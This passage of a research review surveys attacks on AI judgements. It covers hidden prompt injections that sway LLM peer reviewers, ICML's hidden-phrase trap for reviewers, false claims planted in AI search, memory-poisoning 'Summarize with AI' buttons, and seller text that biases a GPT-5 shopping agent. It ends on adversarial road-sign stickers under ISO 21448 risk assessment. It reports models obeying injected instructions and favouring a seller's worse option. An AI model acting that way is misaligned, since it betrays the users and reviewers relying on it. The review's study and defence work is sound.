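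ICML found a handful of cases among the papers it had already accepted for 2025. It reported the authors to its oversight committee but did not reject the papers, because the conference was about a week away. Under the stricter 2026 rules in ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, organisers may reject all of an author's submissions for one attempt, even if some co-authors did not know about it.

### How far hidden text moves a score

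Early tests gave mixed results. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tried one of the real hidden instructions on OpenAI's GPT-4o and found no clear effect, because the model rated the papers highly even without it.

*Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) tested both requests for praise and requests for criticism, which helps to separate an attack's effect from a model's usual tendency to give high ratings. Ten models reviewed 1,000 papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rated 94 per cent of the unaltered papers as at least borderline acceptable, while human reviewers gave such ratings 43 per cent of the time. A request for praise could therefore raise Gemini's rate only slightly, to 100 per cent, but a request for criticism cut it to zero. GPT-5-mini's rate was 54 per cent for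 the unaltered papers, 100 per cent with the request for praise, and zero with the request for criticism.

Three models barely reacted, but more than half of their reviews gave scores that did not exist on the review form. Keuper suggests that a model's ability to follow instructions precisely may make it easier to manipulate.

In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (May 2026), Li, Xiong and colleagues gave 12 models 898 papers from three past AI conferences, with and without a hidden request for a positive review. They took the papers that a model had scored below 8 out of 10 without the request and counted how many reached 8 or more with it. A score of 8 is the level of a clear acceptance. The table gives the lowest and highest results across the three conferences for five of the models.

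| Model | Papers scored below 8 without hidden text | Share of those raised to 8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 28–70% | 26–94% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13–44% | 63–69% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 6–29% | 25–68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53–100% | 0–8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88–97% | 0.3–5% |

The rates for Gemini 3 Flash apply only to the minority of papers it had not already scored at 8 or above. Of all papers, the hidden text raised 8 to 29 per cent to that level, depending on the conference. GPT-5.4 scored more strictly, so its papers may have had further to rise. But the hidden text raised its score by any amount in only 7 to 13 per cent of cases, which suggests that the model did resist the attack.

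That resistance may not extend to other instructions, because Li and colleagues used only one in their main test. When they varied the wording for Gemini 3 Flash, the effect ranged from slight to almost complete control of the result. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found that general requests for praise raised ratings only modestly. A request aimed at the rating itself produced the top score in 30 per cent of GPT-5-mini's reviews and nearly 57 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's.

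A simple defence is to give the model each page as an image, so that it receives only what a person could see. When Keuper uploaded test files, ChatGPT read the white text but Gemini's web service did not, apparently because it processed the pages as images.

### Higher scores without hidden text

Authors can also raise the scores that AI reviewers give their papers by rewriting the visible text. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) argues that hidden instructions are a security flaw that developers can patch, whereas a preference for certain kinds of presentation is a fault in AI reviewing itself.

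*Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) describes an attack that reworded only a paper's abstract. The researchers mainly tested it on rejected papers, whose authors have the strongest reason to try it. For more than 60 per cent of the papers, the attack raised the average score from eight AI reviews by a statistically significant amount. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites an experiment in which rewriting papers without changing the science raised scores by 0.45 points on average. It also cites a benchmark in which changing only the figures affected scores.

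Conferences can hardly ban authors from rewording abstracts to raise a model's score, because researchers revise their abstracts all the time. An author who uses AI to polish a clumsy summary may get the same advantage without intending to manipulate anyone, and the organisers could not tell from the paper what the author intended. In both cases, the weakness is that the model's score depends on wording that has no bearing on the science.

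### Conferences that hide text themselves

ICML has also used hidden text to catch reviewers who broke its rules on language models. In 2026 it banned some reviewers from using them, with their prior agreement. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers checked. For each paper, they drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the file to include both in the review. A reviewer who gave the file to a chatbot and copied out its answer would probably submit both phrases. The chance of drawing any particular pair was less than one in ten billion.

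The organisers found violations in 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, about 1 per cent of all reviews. A person checked every flagged review. ICML then rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of those reviewers, under a rule that holds some authors responsible for their own reviewing. The organisers put the probability of even one false accusation at 0.0001.

The true number of violations was probably higher, because the method catches only careless copying and reviewers could read about it online for almost the whole review period.

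The organisers' check also depends on models following hidden instructions, the same weakness that dishonest authors exploit. In tests before the deadline, most leading models followed the hidden instruction more than 80 per cent of the time. If developers train models to ignore all hidden instructions, both the check and the attack will stop working.

NeurIPS, another large AI conference, hid text in its papers in 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer found hidden instructions in a paper he was reviewing and initially rejected it because he thought the authors had put them there. He changed his mind after finding similar text in a second paper. Auer fears that other reviewers made the same mistake and never corrected it.

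Auer also objects that the trap treats reviewers as suspects. Nihar Shah, who led ICML's effort, reports "overwhelming support" from researchers tired of reviews copied from AI. ICML's approach seems defensible, since its reviewers had agreed to the rule and the random phrases made false accusations very unlikely. But organisers should tell all reviewers in advance that files may contain hidden text, so that reviewers don't blame authors for it. The warning would do little to weaken the trap, because news of the method spreads anyway.

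### Invented facts in AI search

In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain reported that he had planted a false claim in several chatbots' answers by publishing an article on his own website. The article ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs and put him first. The contest and some of the competitors were fictional. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and the AI summaries above Google's search results were repeating the ranking as fact, he told Scientific American (*The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*). Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) adds that Google's Gemini also repeated the claim, but Anthropic's Claude did not.

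Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that almost nobody searches for the topic Germain chose, so a single page could dominate it. When Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival article with herself in first place, the AI still named him. Germain suspects his claim had gained weight because the BBC and several blogs had mentioned it by then, although the BBC article made clear it was false.

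*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) measured the effect more systematically. The researchers invented ten harmless topics, including a smart-home device, a television show and a snack shop, and published three posts about each. Every day for a week, they asked ten AI search services three questions about each topic. Of the 2,100 answers, 32.4 per cent cited one of the posts and 28.8 per cent repeated an invented detail from the posts.

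The rates varied by topic, with invented details appearing in 47.6 per cent of the answers about the snack shop and 16.7 per cent of those about the smart-home device. One topic produced no citations, apparently because the services misread its name. As in Germain's test, no truthful page contradicted the posts, so these rates do not show how easily someone could replace a well-documented fact in the answers.

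Google and OpenAI told Germain that they knew about the problem and were working on it. By mid-May 2026, Google had changed its spam rules to cover attempts to manipulate AI answers in its search engine, a change Gizmodo links to criticism of Google's AI answers. Google may lower an offending site's ranking or remove the site from results. The rule lets Google punish deception it has discovered, but Google still has to work out which claims are false.

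### Recommendations planted in an assistant's memory

Some companies have tried to influence an AI assistant's recommendations beyond a single conversation. They put a "Summarize with AI" button on a web page, and clicking it opens the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

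Microsoft (2026) looked for such requests in emailed links over 60 days. It found 50 different requests from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products. Ready-made tools for building the buttons were freely available.

These figures count attempts, and Microsoft gives no success rate. It reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time. Its examples of harm are hypothetical, such as a finance chief who commits millions to a supplier because of a button clicked weeks earlier.

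Microsoft has since strengthened Copilot and could no longer reproduce several of the reported behaviours. Users can also inspect and delete what Copilot has saved about them. As a further safeguard, Microsoft separates a user's instructions from outside content, but this may do little against these buttons, because the button's text reaches the assistant as the user's own request.

### Why a false fact is harder to filter

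Microsoft advises security teams to search links for words typical of instructions meant to alter an assistant's memory. This can work because instructions have a recognisable form. But a false claim can read just like a true one. If a web page states that a pill lowered blood pressure in a trial of 400 patients, a filter that examines only the text cannot tell whether the trial took place.

An assistant can compare a document's claims with other sources, which worked in Zscaler's test of the fake DeBank site. But an invented contest or product has no real site to compare it with. An attacker can also publish the same claim in several places, so agreement between sources is good evidence only if they are independent. An assistant that rejected everything it found in only one place would also reject much true information about new products and local businesses.

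Checking every fact would not prevent all skewed advice. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, tested a personal assistant running on GPT-5 that helped users choose between three options. A seller could add text only to its own option, and the listed facts about all three stayed true. In that text, the seller instructed the assistant to favour its option and connect it to the user's needs, which the assistant knew but the seller did not.

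In three test environments, this raised the share of users who accepted the seller's option by an average of 34, 47 and 77 percentage points. In a third of the tasks, the option was worse than the alternatives in quality and cost. The users were language models, so the size of the effect on people is unknown. The assistant's advice could consist entirely of true statements chosen to serve the seller, so a fact-checker might find nothing wrong with it.

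### Is a skewed judgement a hazard?

An AI's verdict causes no harm until someone relies on it. Even so, OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, treats Microsoft's findings as an incident or hazard, because biased recommendations do indirect harm by making answers less trustworthy. Some methods of hazard analysis also count any loss the people concerned want to avoid, not only injury.

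In peer review, a better paper may lose its place to one written to sway an AI reviewer, and later researchers may build on poor work. Other reviewers' scores limit the damage. If one of four scores rises from 5 to 8, the average rises by 0.75 points, which changes the decision only for papers near the threshold.

Hiring may offer less protection. A job application, like a research paper, comes from someone who gains from a favourable verdict. If an employer uses a model to rank applications and reads only the top few, a manipulated application can push a better candidate off the list. That candidate loses a chance at the job and is unlikely to find out why.

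In medicine, a wrong AI answer can lead to physical harm, whether or not someone planted the false information behind it. Germain found AI answers about a medical product that drew on a fake study a company had put online. In January 2026, according to Gizmodo, Google withdrew some AI summaries after The Guardian found inaccurate health information in answers about the liver, though those may have been ordinary errors.

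A skewed judgement is therefore a hazard wherever people act on it without an independent check, and its severity depends on the decision they are making. The maker of a general chatbot can't assign a single severity to the weakness, because it doesn't know whether the next user will ask about hot dogs or liver disease.

It is also unsettled who should answer for the harm. ICML punishes authors, Google punishes websites, and Microsoft has changed its own product. Germain points out that Section 230, a US law, generally protects internet companies from liability for what their users post, but a chatbot's answer comes from the company itself. If courts accept that distinction, a company could be liable for repeating a false claim that a stranger planted.

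## How the safety standard ISO 21448 treats deliberate manipulation

ISO 21448, a voluntary standard, covers weaknesses in a car's perception and excludes "cybersecurity threats". A sticker made to fool a car's camera exploits a weakness in perception, but it may also be a cybersecurity threat. Neither the standard's scope nor its definitions mention this case, so two carmakers could follow the text faithfully and still assign different teams to look for the danger.

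### From a trigger to an injury

ISO 21448 describes harm as the end of a chain that runs from a triggering condition through a functional insufficiency to hazardous behaviour. If the insufficiency is in one part of the car, such as the camera software, that part first gives a wrong result, which the standard calls an output insufficiency. The wrong result, alone or combined with errors in other parts, then contributes to the car's hazardous behaviour. This behaviour causes harm only if someone is in danger at that moment and nobody gains control in time.

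The chain of events leading to harm can be interrupted at any step. In the Irvine team's first simulation of altered stop signs, the tracking software made up for the detector's misses, but nothing in the Teslas that McAfee tested corrected the camera's misreading. ISO calls a weakness that leads directly to hazardous behaviour a single-point insufficiency. A weakness that leads to hazardous behaviour only in combination with others is called a multiple-point insufficiency.

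A triggering condition is often a combination of circumstances. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a paper on analysing such errors, gives the example of a car that fails to detect an object. The triggering condition includes the object and whatever makes it hard to detect, such as bad weather or the object's unusual appearance. A sticker gives a sign an unusual appearance regardless of who put it there.

ISO 21448 also covers misuse of the car that the maker could reasonably foresee. Direct misuse can trigger hazardous behaviour, as when a driver switches on a motorway function in a town and the car does not react to a stop sign. Indirect misuse makes the hazardous behaviour harder to control or worsens its consequences. ISO's example is a driver who falls asleep while using a hands-free system with "known perception issues".

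In 2019, Tesla replied to Keen Lab that drivers should always be ready to override the system. Under ISO 21448, published three years later, this answer would not be sufficient, because the maker also has to consider drivers who are not ready.

### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts the situations a car may meet into four areas, according to whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous.

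| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The engineers know that the car may behave dangerously | The engineers know that the car copes |
| Unknown | The car may behave dangerously, but nobody has discovered this yet | The car would cope, but nobody has checked |

ISO 21448 aims to shrink both the known and the unknown hazardous areas. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) explains that engineers make an unknown hazard known by identifying it, and make a hazard safe by mitigating it. The 2022 edition of the standard added a stage after the car goes on sale, in which the maker watches for incidents and resolves them.

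If the standard's scope includes attacks like McAfee's strip of tape, the misreading it caused was presumably an unknown hazardous scenario until McAfee told Tesla and Mobileye about it, and a known one afterwards. Without a fix for the existing cars, it would have remained a known hazardous scenario.

### What the text includes and excludes

Seven passages in ISO 21448 are relevant to how it treats deliberate manipulation. Four of them come from a list in the introduction that matches causes of hazardous events with the standards that cover them.

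| Where | Wording | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | "cybersecurity threats" | Outside ISO 21448 |
| Scope | "deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use" | Outside ISO 21448, as "feature abuse" |
| Note on misuse | "use of the system with the intention to cause harm" | Does not count as misuse |
| List of causes | "Functional insufficiencies of artificial intelligence-based algorithms" | ISO 21448 |
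| List of causes | "Reasonably foreseeable misuse by the user or by other road participants" | ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 |
| List of causes | "Impact from vehicle surroundings", for example other users, passive infrastructure and weather | ISO 21448, ISO 26262 and others |
| List of causes | "Attack exploiting vehicle security vulnerabilities" | ISO/SAE 21434 |

The two exclusions in the scope, "cybersecurity threats" and "feature abuse", are not entirely clear. ISO 21448 does not include "cybersecurity threats" among the terms it defines. "Feature abuse" seems to concern people who use or modify the car. In ISO's *Road vehicles* (2019), the forerunner of the present standard, it meant "intentional alteration to the system operation". The newer wording is wider, since a person can violate a system's intended use without altering anything. But it still does not seem to cover someone who puts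 a sticker on a road sign, because that person neither alters the car nor uses it.

The note on misuse excludes harmful intent from the meaning of "misuse", but it does not exclude every harmful act from the standard. A malicious sticker that does not count as misuse could still count as an effect of the car's surroundings. ISO's examples of surroundings include passive infrastructure, and its definition of a scene lists traffic signs as something a scene can contain.

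### One sign, three causes

Suppose a car reads a 30 mph sign as 80 and speeds up. Passing lorries may have splashed mud over part of the 3. A student may have put a joke sticker there without thinking about cars. Or someone may have chosen a sticker and its position to make cars misread the sign.

Suppose also that the camera records nearly the same picture each time. The functional insufficiency is then the same, because the model always relies too heavily on one part of the digit. So are the car's behaviour and the danger to a child crossing the road. The assignment in the next table is an interpretation, since none of the seven passages mentions an altered sign.

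| What covers the digit | Cause that fits | Exclusion that may apply | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mud | Vehicle surroundings | None | ISO 21448 |
| A joke sticker | Vehicle surroundings, perhaps foreseeable misuse by others | None clearly | ISO 21448 |
| A sticker made to fool cars | Vehicle surroundings, or an attack | "Cybersecurity threats" | Open to dispute |

The student acted deliberately but intended no harm and was not using a driving system, so neither the note on misuse nor the clause on feature abuse fits well. A maker can also easily foresee that people will put stickers on signs. The sticker made to fool cars fits two entries in the list of causes, and each leads to a different standard.

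Some people mean to fool a car without hurting anyone, as Jason Carr seems to have done when he stopped Waymo cars with a stop sign on his T-shirt. The standard's note on misuse would not exclude what he did, because it applies only to actions intended to cause harm, but the exclusion of cybersecurity threats might rule it out.

The car's records would show a partly covered digit in all three cases. To classify the incident by motive, the company would have to find out who covered the digit and why, which would rarely be possible.

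### Three possible readings

A company can take "cybersecurity threats" to mean every attempt to deceive the car. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) comes close to this reading. It presents a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) for an emergency brake that uses machine learning to detect pedestrians. The researchers read the standard, then still a draft, as explicitly excluding "antagonistic attacks", so they left security out. This was reasonable in a research project that stated the limit openly, but at a carmaker it is safe only if another team covers what the safety team leaves out.

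A narrower reading excludes only attacks through the car's electronics. The list of causes refers to ISO/SAE 21434, the security standard, only for an attack on "vehicle security vulnerabilities", and putting a sticker on a sign doesn't involve breaking into the car's systems. The safety team would then be responsible for all three signs. But security engineers may reasonably use "vulnerabilities" for any weakness that an attacker can exploit, including a model's misreading of altered signs.

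The text can also be read as dividing the work between the safety and security teams. ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies and excludes threats, and the sticker made to fool cars involves both. The safety team would handle the misreading and its correction, whatever the cause, and the security team would assess who might exploit it and how. ISO already assigns the effects of a car's surroundings to several standards at once. It assigns attacks to ISO/SAE 21434 alone, which counts against this reading, but the same list assigns the insufficiencies of AI algorithms to ISO 21448, with no exception for those an attacker has discovered. Dividing the work therefore seems the best reading, and it also makes a team responsible for every part of the problem.

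### Why leave attackers to security specialists?

If the safety and security teams each analyse the same sticker from scratch, they duplicate work and may reach different conclusions. Security specialists also have a method designed for analysing attacks, called threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), which rates how feasible an attack is.

Safety engineers more often work with rates of accidents or errors. ISO suggests that a maker could use traffic statistics to set a reasonable level of risk, such as one accident in a certain number of kilometres. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, published by Britain's standards body BSI, shows how engineers turn a rate into a requirement for a traffic-sign detector. Hawkins starts from a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, allows for braking distance and the number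 of frames the car needs, and concludes that the detector must correctly detect stop signs in 95 per cent of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.

This kind of rule works for mud, which obscures some views more or less at random, but an attacker can defeat it. Suppose a car passes 100 stop signs and records the same number of frames of each. It detects 99 of them in 98 per cent of frames but never detects the last one, which an attacker has chosen and put a sticker on. Overall, the car still detects the signs in 97 per cent of frames and meets the requirement.

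Security standards have also begun to cover such inputs explicitly. *prEN 18282*, a draft European standard connected with the EU's AI Act, covers adversarial examples and poisoned training data, and gives criteria for deciding whether a technical or organisational measure is adequate. If security engineers must meet those criteria anyway, a second set in a safety standard could conflict with them.

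### Does publishing an attack make it a known hazard?

The argument for including attacks begins with the four areas. Once researchers publish an attack showing that a certain change to a sign leads to a certain misreading, the scenario is known, and ISO 21448 expects makers to deal with known hazardous scenarios.

However, a scenario doesn't fall within the standard's scope just because carmakers know about it. They also know that thieves copy wireless keys, and nobody treats that as a failure of perception. The four areas only classify scenarios that are already in scope.

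A published attack can establish that an insufficiency exists. McAfee's tape on a speed-limit sign showed that the camera system could mistake a 3 for an 8. The standard covers that insufficiency however the maker learned of it, so the safety team has to ask what else might trigger it, such as dirt, damage or graffiti.

Whether an accident could have the same effect as an attack depends on the attack. A two-inch strip of tape resembles a scratch or a smear, so an accident could plausibly have the same effect. A computed pattern may have no natural equivalent. *Off the Rails* found that a patch with a random texture did not reproduce the effect of the designed one. The risk of an accidental match for such a pattern may be close to zero, and a safety team that considers only accidents would be right to accept that risk. Whether the maker corrects the weakness then depends entirely on the security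 team.

Some researchers think safety methods suit attacks better than the standard's exclusion of them implies. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) acknowledges that research on adversarial examples usually counts as cybersecurity, but points out that malicious signs and obstacles are part of the environment a car has to operate in. It also proposes using adversarial patterns to imitate bad weather and sensor failures in tests. A carmaker could then learn about both accidents and attacks from the same experiments.

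*Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* (2021) applied ISO 21448's improvement cycle to attacks on sensors. In that cycle, engineers start with the specification, identify hazardous scenarios, and modify the design to reduce the danger. The framework examines which parts of a car fail and which stay safe when an attacker has compromised some of its sensors. Engineers can do this without estimating how likely the attack is. The paper also notes that ISO/SAE 21434 covers how to manage security risk and leaves specific attacks out of scope, so leaving the sticker to that standard does not guarantee that anyone will test the camera with one.

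Engineers can overlook a danger that falls between two teams' work, as has already happened within safety engineering. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers still often assume, wrongly, that parts with the lowest classification under ISO 26262, the standard for faults, cannot cause the hazards that ISO 21448 covers. In its example, a hands-off driving feature switches on when it should not. The fault analysis required no special safety measures because the driver remained responsible for the car, but the ISO 21448 analysis identified a hazard that could cause severe injuries. Engineers can also overlook a danger that falls between safety and security, where the teams have less in common.

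### What ISO's newer documents on AI add

In December 2024, ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800), which extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to a car's AI components. The document leaves hazard analysis to the existing standards, so it does not settle who should analyse the sticker.

According to *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), ISO/PAS 8800 suggests "adversarial testing" and "robustness testing" as ways to address value alignment, meaning whether a model behaves in line with human values. The paper explains adversarial testing in this context as checking a model for harmful capabilities, or for problems that arise where a company uses it. That is different from testing a camera with altered signs. The paper also describes the methods in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 as incomplete for cars that use large language models.

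A reporting rule in ISO/PAS 8800 may help more. According to Hawkins, the team that develops the AI must identify the inputs for which the AI fails its safety requirements and report them to the team responsible for the whole vehicle. If the developers found that tape on a digit caused misreadings, they would have to report it. The rule, as Hawkins presents it, makes no exception for tape placed on purpose.

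The team could avoid this duty by defining the expected inputs as clean, standard signs, which would exclude a sign with tape on it. But Hawkins describes engineers refining this definition as they learn which features of the environment affect the model, so a published attack ought to widen it. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that a car also needs an acceptably safe response when an unforeseen event suddenly takes it outside the conditions it was designed for.

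ISO/TS 5083 (*Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems*, 2025) connects safety and security more directly than ISO 21448 does. It covers levels 3 and 4 of driving automation, on a scale from 0 to 5. At these levels, the system drives and monitors the road itself. The foreword lists "connections to cybersecurity concerns" among the main changes from an earlier report, and one clause covers monitoring cybersecurity after the cars enter service. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) describes this monitoring as one of the document's main emphases. Monitoring can reveal an altered sign, but usually only after a car has encountered it. ISO/TS 5083 exempts systems that were already in operation or development when it was published.

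ISO/TS 5083 may once have been meant to cover AI safety and security together. *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) gave the title of a planned annex as "Safety and cybersecurity for AI", but the published annex has only "safety" in its title. The change does not show whether any content was also removed. Neither ISO/TS 5083 nor ISO/PAS 8800 lists a heading on adversarial inputs in its table of contents.

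### Where the revision stands

ISO plans to revise all three documents. Its functional safety group began work on the second edition of ISO 21448 in October 2025, according to *Road vehicles*, a project entry from Germany's standards body, DIN. By July 2026 the project had reached the working-draft stage, an early one. The scope listed for the new edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* still contains both exclusions in the same words. The drafters may have carried over the old text, so this is weak evidence that they have considered stickers and decided to leave them out.

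ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026, after two earlier proposals for a successor had failed, according to ISO's entry for *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). ISO has also begun a new series of standards numbered 8800. The first part, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, will define the vocabulary, and would be a natural place to settle whether an altered sign counts as a cause of AI error, an attack or both.

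*China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026) reports on an international project on AI safety in cars, led jointly by Chinese and American experts. Li Bo, a researcher at China's institute for automotive standards, said the project would turn general principles into measurable ones. Li's example was a limit of one failure in 10,000 hours of operation, which engineers would divide among the car's AI subsystems in different scenarios. With enough driving data, a carmaker could check whether failures caused by mud stay within such a limit, but it could not learn from that data how often someone will deliberately alter a sign.

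## Rating accidents and attacks in one risk assessment

Safety and security engineers who share the work on an altered road sign need a way to compare their findings. Safety engineers rate a danger with hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), from ISO 26262. Security engineers use threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), from ISO/SAE 21434. In April 2026, three researchers in Karlsruhe published a procedure that combines the two methods. It requires both teams to describe the same system, but they can't use it to estimate how often someone will attack.

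### How HARA works

Engineers begin a HARA by defining the function to analyse, such as automatic braking. They list the ways it could fail and the driving situations in which each failure would be dangerous. They then rate each combination of failure and situation on three scales.

| Scale | Question | Lowest and highest rating |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How badly could people be hurt? | S0, no injuries; S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries |
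| Exposure | How often is a car in a situation where the failure would be dangerous? | E0, practically never; E4, on almost every drive |
| Controllability | Could the driver or someone else prevent the harm? | C0, easily; C3, hardly or not at all |

Together, the ratings give an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D. Level D requires the strictest development and testing, while the mildest combinations of ratings need only ordinary quality management. For each hazard with an ASIL, the engineers write a safety goal, a top-level requirement for the car.

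For a failure that could kill someone and that no driver could control, exposure determines the level, which is D at E4, C at E3, B at E2 and A at E1.

The exposure rating describes the driving situation, and the engineers assume that the failure occurs. This works well for a broken part, because the fault and the situation are separate. An altered sign could count as either the fault or part of the situation. If the situation is "the car approaches a stop sign", the exposure is E4 and a fatal, uncontrollable misreading gets level D. If the situation is "the car approaches a stop sign that someone has altered", the exposure is E1 at most, and the same misreading gets level A or no level.

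### How TARA works

In a TARA, security engineers first list the assets, meaning anything whose compromise could cause harm, such as the data from a camera. They describe threat scenarios for each asset, covering who might attack, how, through which weakness and with what result. They rate the impact on safety, money, the car's operation and privacy.

The engineers then work out the steps an attacker would have to take and rate how feasible the attack is. They can base this rating on the time, expertise, inside knowledge, equipment and opportunity that the attack requires. Impact and feasibility together give a risk level, and the company decides whether to avoid the risk, reduce it, share it (for example through insurance) or accept it.

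A TARA can show that an attack is feasible without showing that it is probable. For example, anyone can drop a stone on a car from a bridge, but hardly anyone does.

### The joint procedure

Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, applied both methods to the neural networks that interpret camera images in self-driving cars. Their procedure has six steps:

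1. Both teams agree on what they are analysing. In this case it is perception software that receives camera images and passes a list of objects, or a labelled map of the image, to the planning software.
2. The safety team examines how each weakness could make the software malfunction. The security team lists the assets and what needs protecting in each, such as the integrity of the data.
3. The safety team identifies hazards, and the security team identifies threat scenarios.
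4. The safety team rates severity, exposure and controllability. The security team rates impact and feasibility.
5. The safety team derives an ASIL for each hazard, and the security team derives a risk level for each threat.
6. The safety team writes safety goals, and the security team decides how to treat each risk.

The researchers applied these steps to five limitations of neural networks. One is a lack of robustness, meaning that small changes to the input, including adversarial patches, can degrade a network's performance.

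In the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), the hazard from this limitation is that a crafted input leads to a wrong label, and then to a crash or a missed object. Pavlitska and colleagues gave it the worst controllability rating, C3, because a car at automation level 4 or above has no driver to fall back on. The safety goal is to make perception robust against adversarial manipulation of the sensor inputs or the environment. The safety team's table therefore includes an attack, although ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats.

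In the TARA, the same limitation leads to three threat scenarios.

| Threat scenario | Feasibility | Risk level | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker places a crafted object in the scene, which adds malicious noise to the sensor data | Medium: requires physical access | High | Reduce the risk through robust training and detection |
| An attacker uploads manipulated images to the training data | High: easy to insert | High | Reduce the risk by monitoring the integrity of the data |
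| A sticker on a vehicle makes the network see an empty road | Medium: requires physical proximity | High | Reduce the risk through physical robustness and adversarial training, which uses attack examples |

The crafted object and the sticker are environmental attacks. Manipulated training data changes the model itself, so it calls for a different defence.

Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that these ratings are their own judgements, not measurements, and leave incident data and the views of several experts to future work. Another team could reasonably choose different ratings. For example, the high feasibility rating for inserting training images depends on outsiders being able to contribute to the data, which a carmaker that collects all its own images would dispute.

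One of their reasons also shows how easy it is to confuse the two methods. They rated the feasibility of a network's failure on unfamiliar objects as medium because such inputs are rare. Rarity is a good reason to expect few accidents, but it matters much less for an attack, because an attacker can make a rare object and put it on the road.

The procedure produces an ASIL and a risk level, with no way to convert one into the other. Its main benefit is that the teams can compare the two results. Pavlitska and colleagues judged that implausible outputs, such as a pedestrian floating in mid-air, matter relatively little for safety but more for security, because an attacker could cause them deliberately. A company that ran only a HARA might give this weakness too little attention.

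### An attacker chooses the sign

How often an error happens by accident is a poor guide to attacks, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that dirt or damage makes a car misread a stop sign once in every 10 million passes, and that a manufacturer's cars pass stop signs 1 million times a day. The manufacturer can expect one misreading every ten days.

Now suppose that someone alters one sign on a busy road. If 500 cars with the weakness pass it each day and 20 per cent misread it, that makes 100 misreadings a day, a thousand times as many as occur naturally.

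Across the fleet, that is still only 1 misreading in 10,000 passes. But the attacker can choose a junction where a misreading is especially dangerous, whereas dirt is just as likely to cover a sign on an empty road.

The calculation has three factors: the number of altered signs, the number of affected cars that pass each one, and the share that misread it. The maker can estimate the number of cars from traffic data and measure the share in tests. Only the number of altered signs depends on what attackers decide to do.

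The maker may not need to know that number exactly. With these figures, one altered sign causes as many misreadings in a day as natural triggers cause in 1,000 days. Attacks would be the larger source of misreadings if such a sign were up for more than one day in every 1,000. It is easier to judge whether attacks are likely to exceed that threshold than to predict how many there will be.

The example counts misreadings, most of which might not lead to a crash. People might also find and remove the sign after the first accident. But 100 is so much larger than 0.1 that the maker could reduce the attack figure considerably and still reach the same conclusion.

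### Other ways to estimate likelihood

Researchers have also tried to measure how hard an attack is, rank attacks by their appeal to an attacker, and test what happens if an attack succeeds, but none of these methods predicts how many people will attempt one.

In *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2023), Hamon and Junklewitz of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tried to repeat GRAPHITE, a published attack on a traffic-sign classifier. GRAPHITE computes a patch for a sign and tests it in many simulated views. The researchers chose the version that requires full knowledge of the model.

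The published description omitted some of the settings, and the published code had technical faults, so the researchers wrote their own version. It succeeded in 75.4 per cent of the simulated views, close to the original 77.5 per cent. With a different set of simulated views, the rate fell to 55.0 per cent. In another experiment, changing the perspective reduced the success rate from 70 to 23 per cent, and combining several changes reduced it to between 7 and 18 per cent.

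They also printed patches and put them on a real stop sign in a laboratory. The attack held up fairly well when the lighting changed, but a small change in the camera's angle could make it succeed or fail. Despite their expertise, the researchers could not find a reliable way to make working patches in the time they had. They concluded that an attacker on real roads would need considerable resources and knowledge, and that this should lower the threat rating, especially since altering a sign at random might have a similar effect.

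This is useful evidence for the parts of a TARA that concern time and expertise, but it comes from only one attack on one research model, and other groups have misled production cars. Hamon and Junklewitz also left out attackers' motives, about which there is little evidence. They thought the likelihood of an attack on traffic signs was hard to estimate, and expected their analysis to change substantially if someone could attack a whole fleet.

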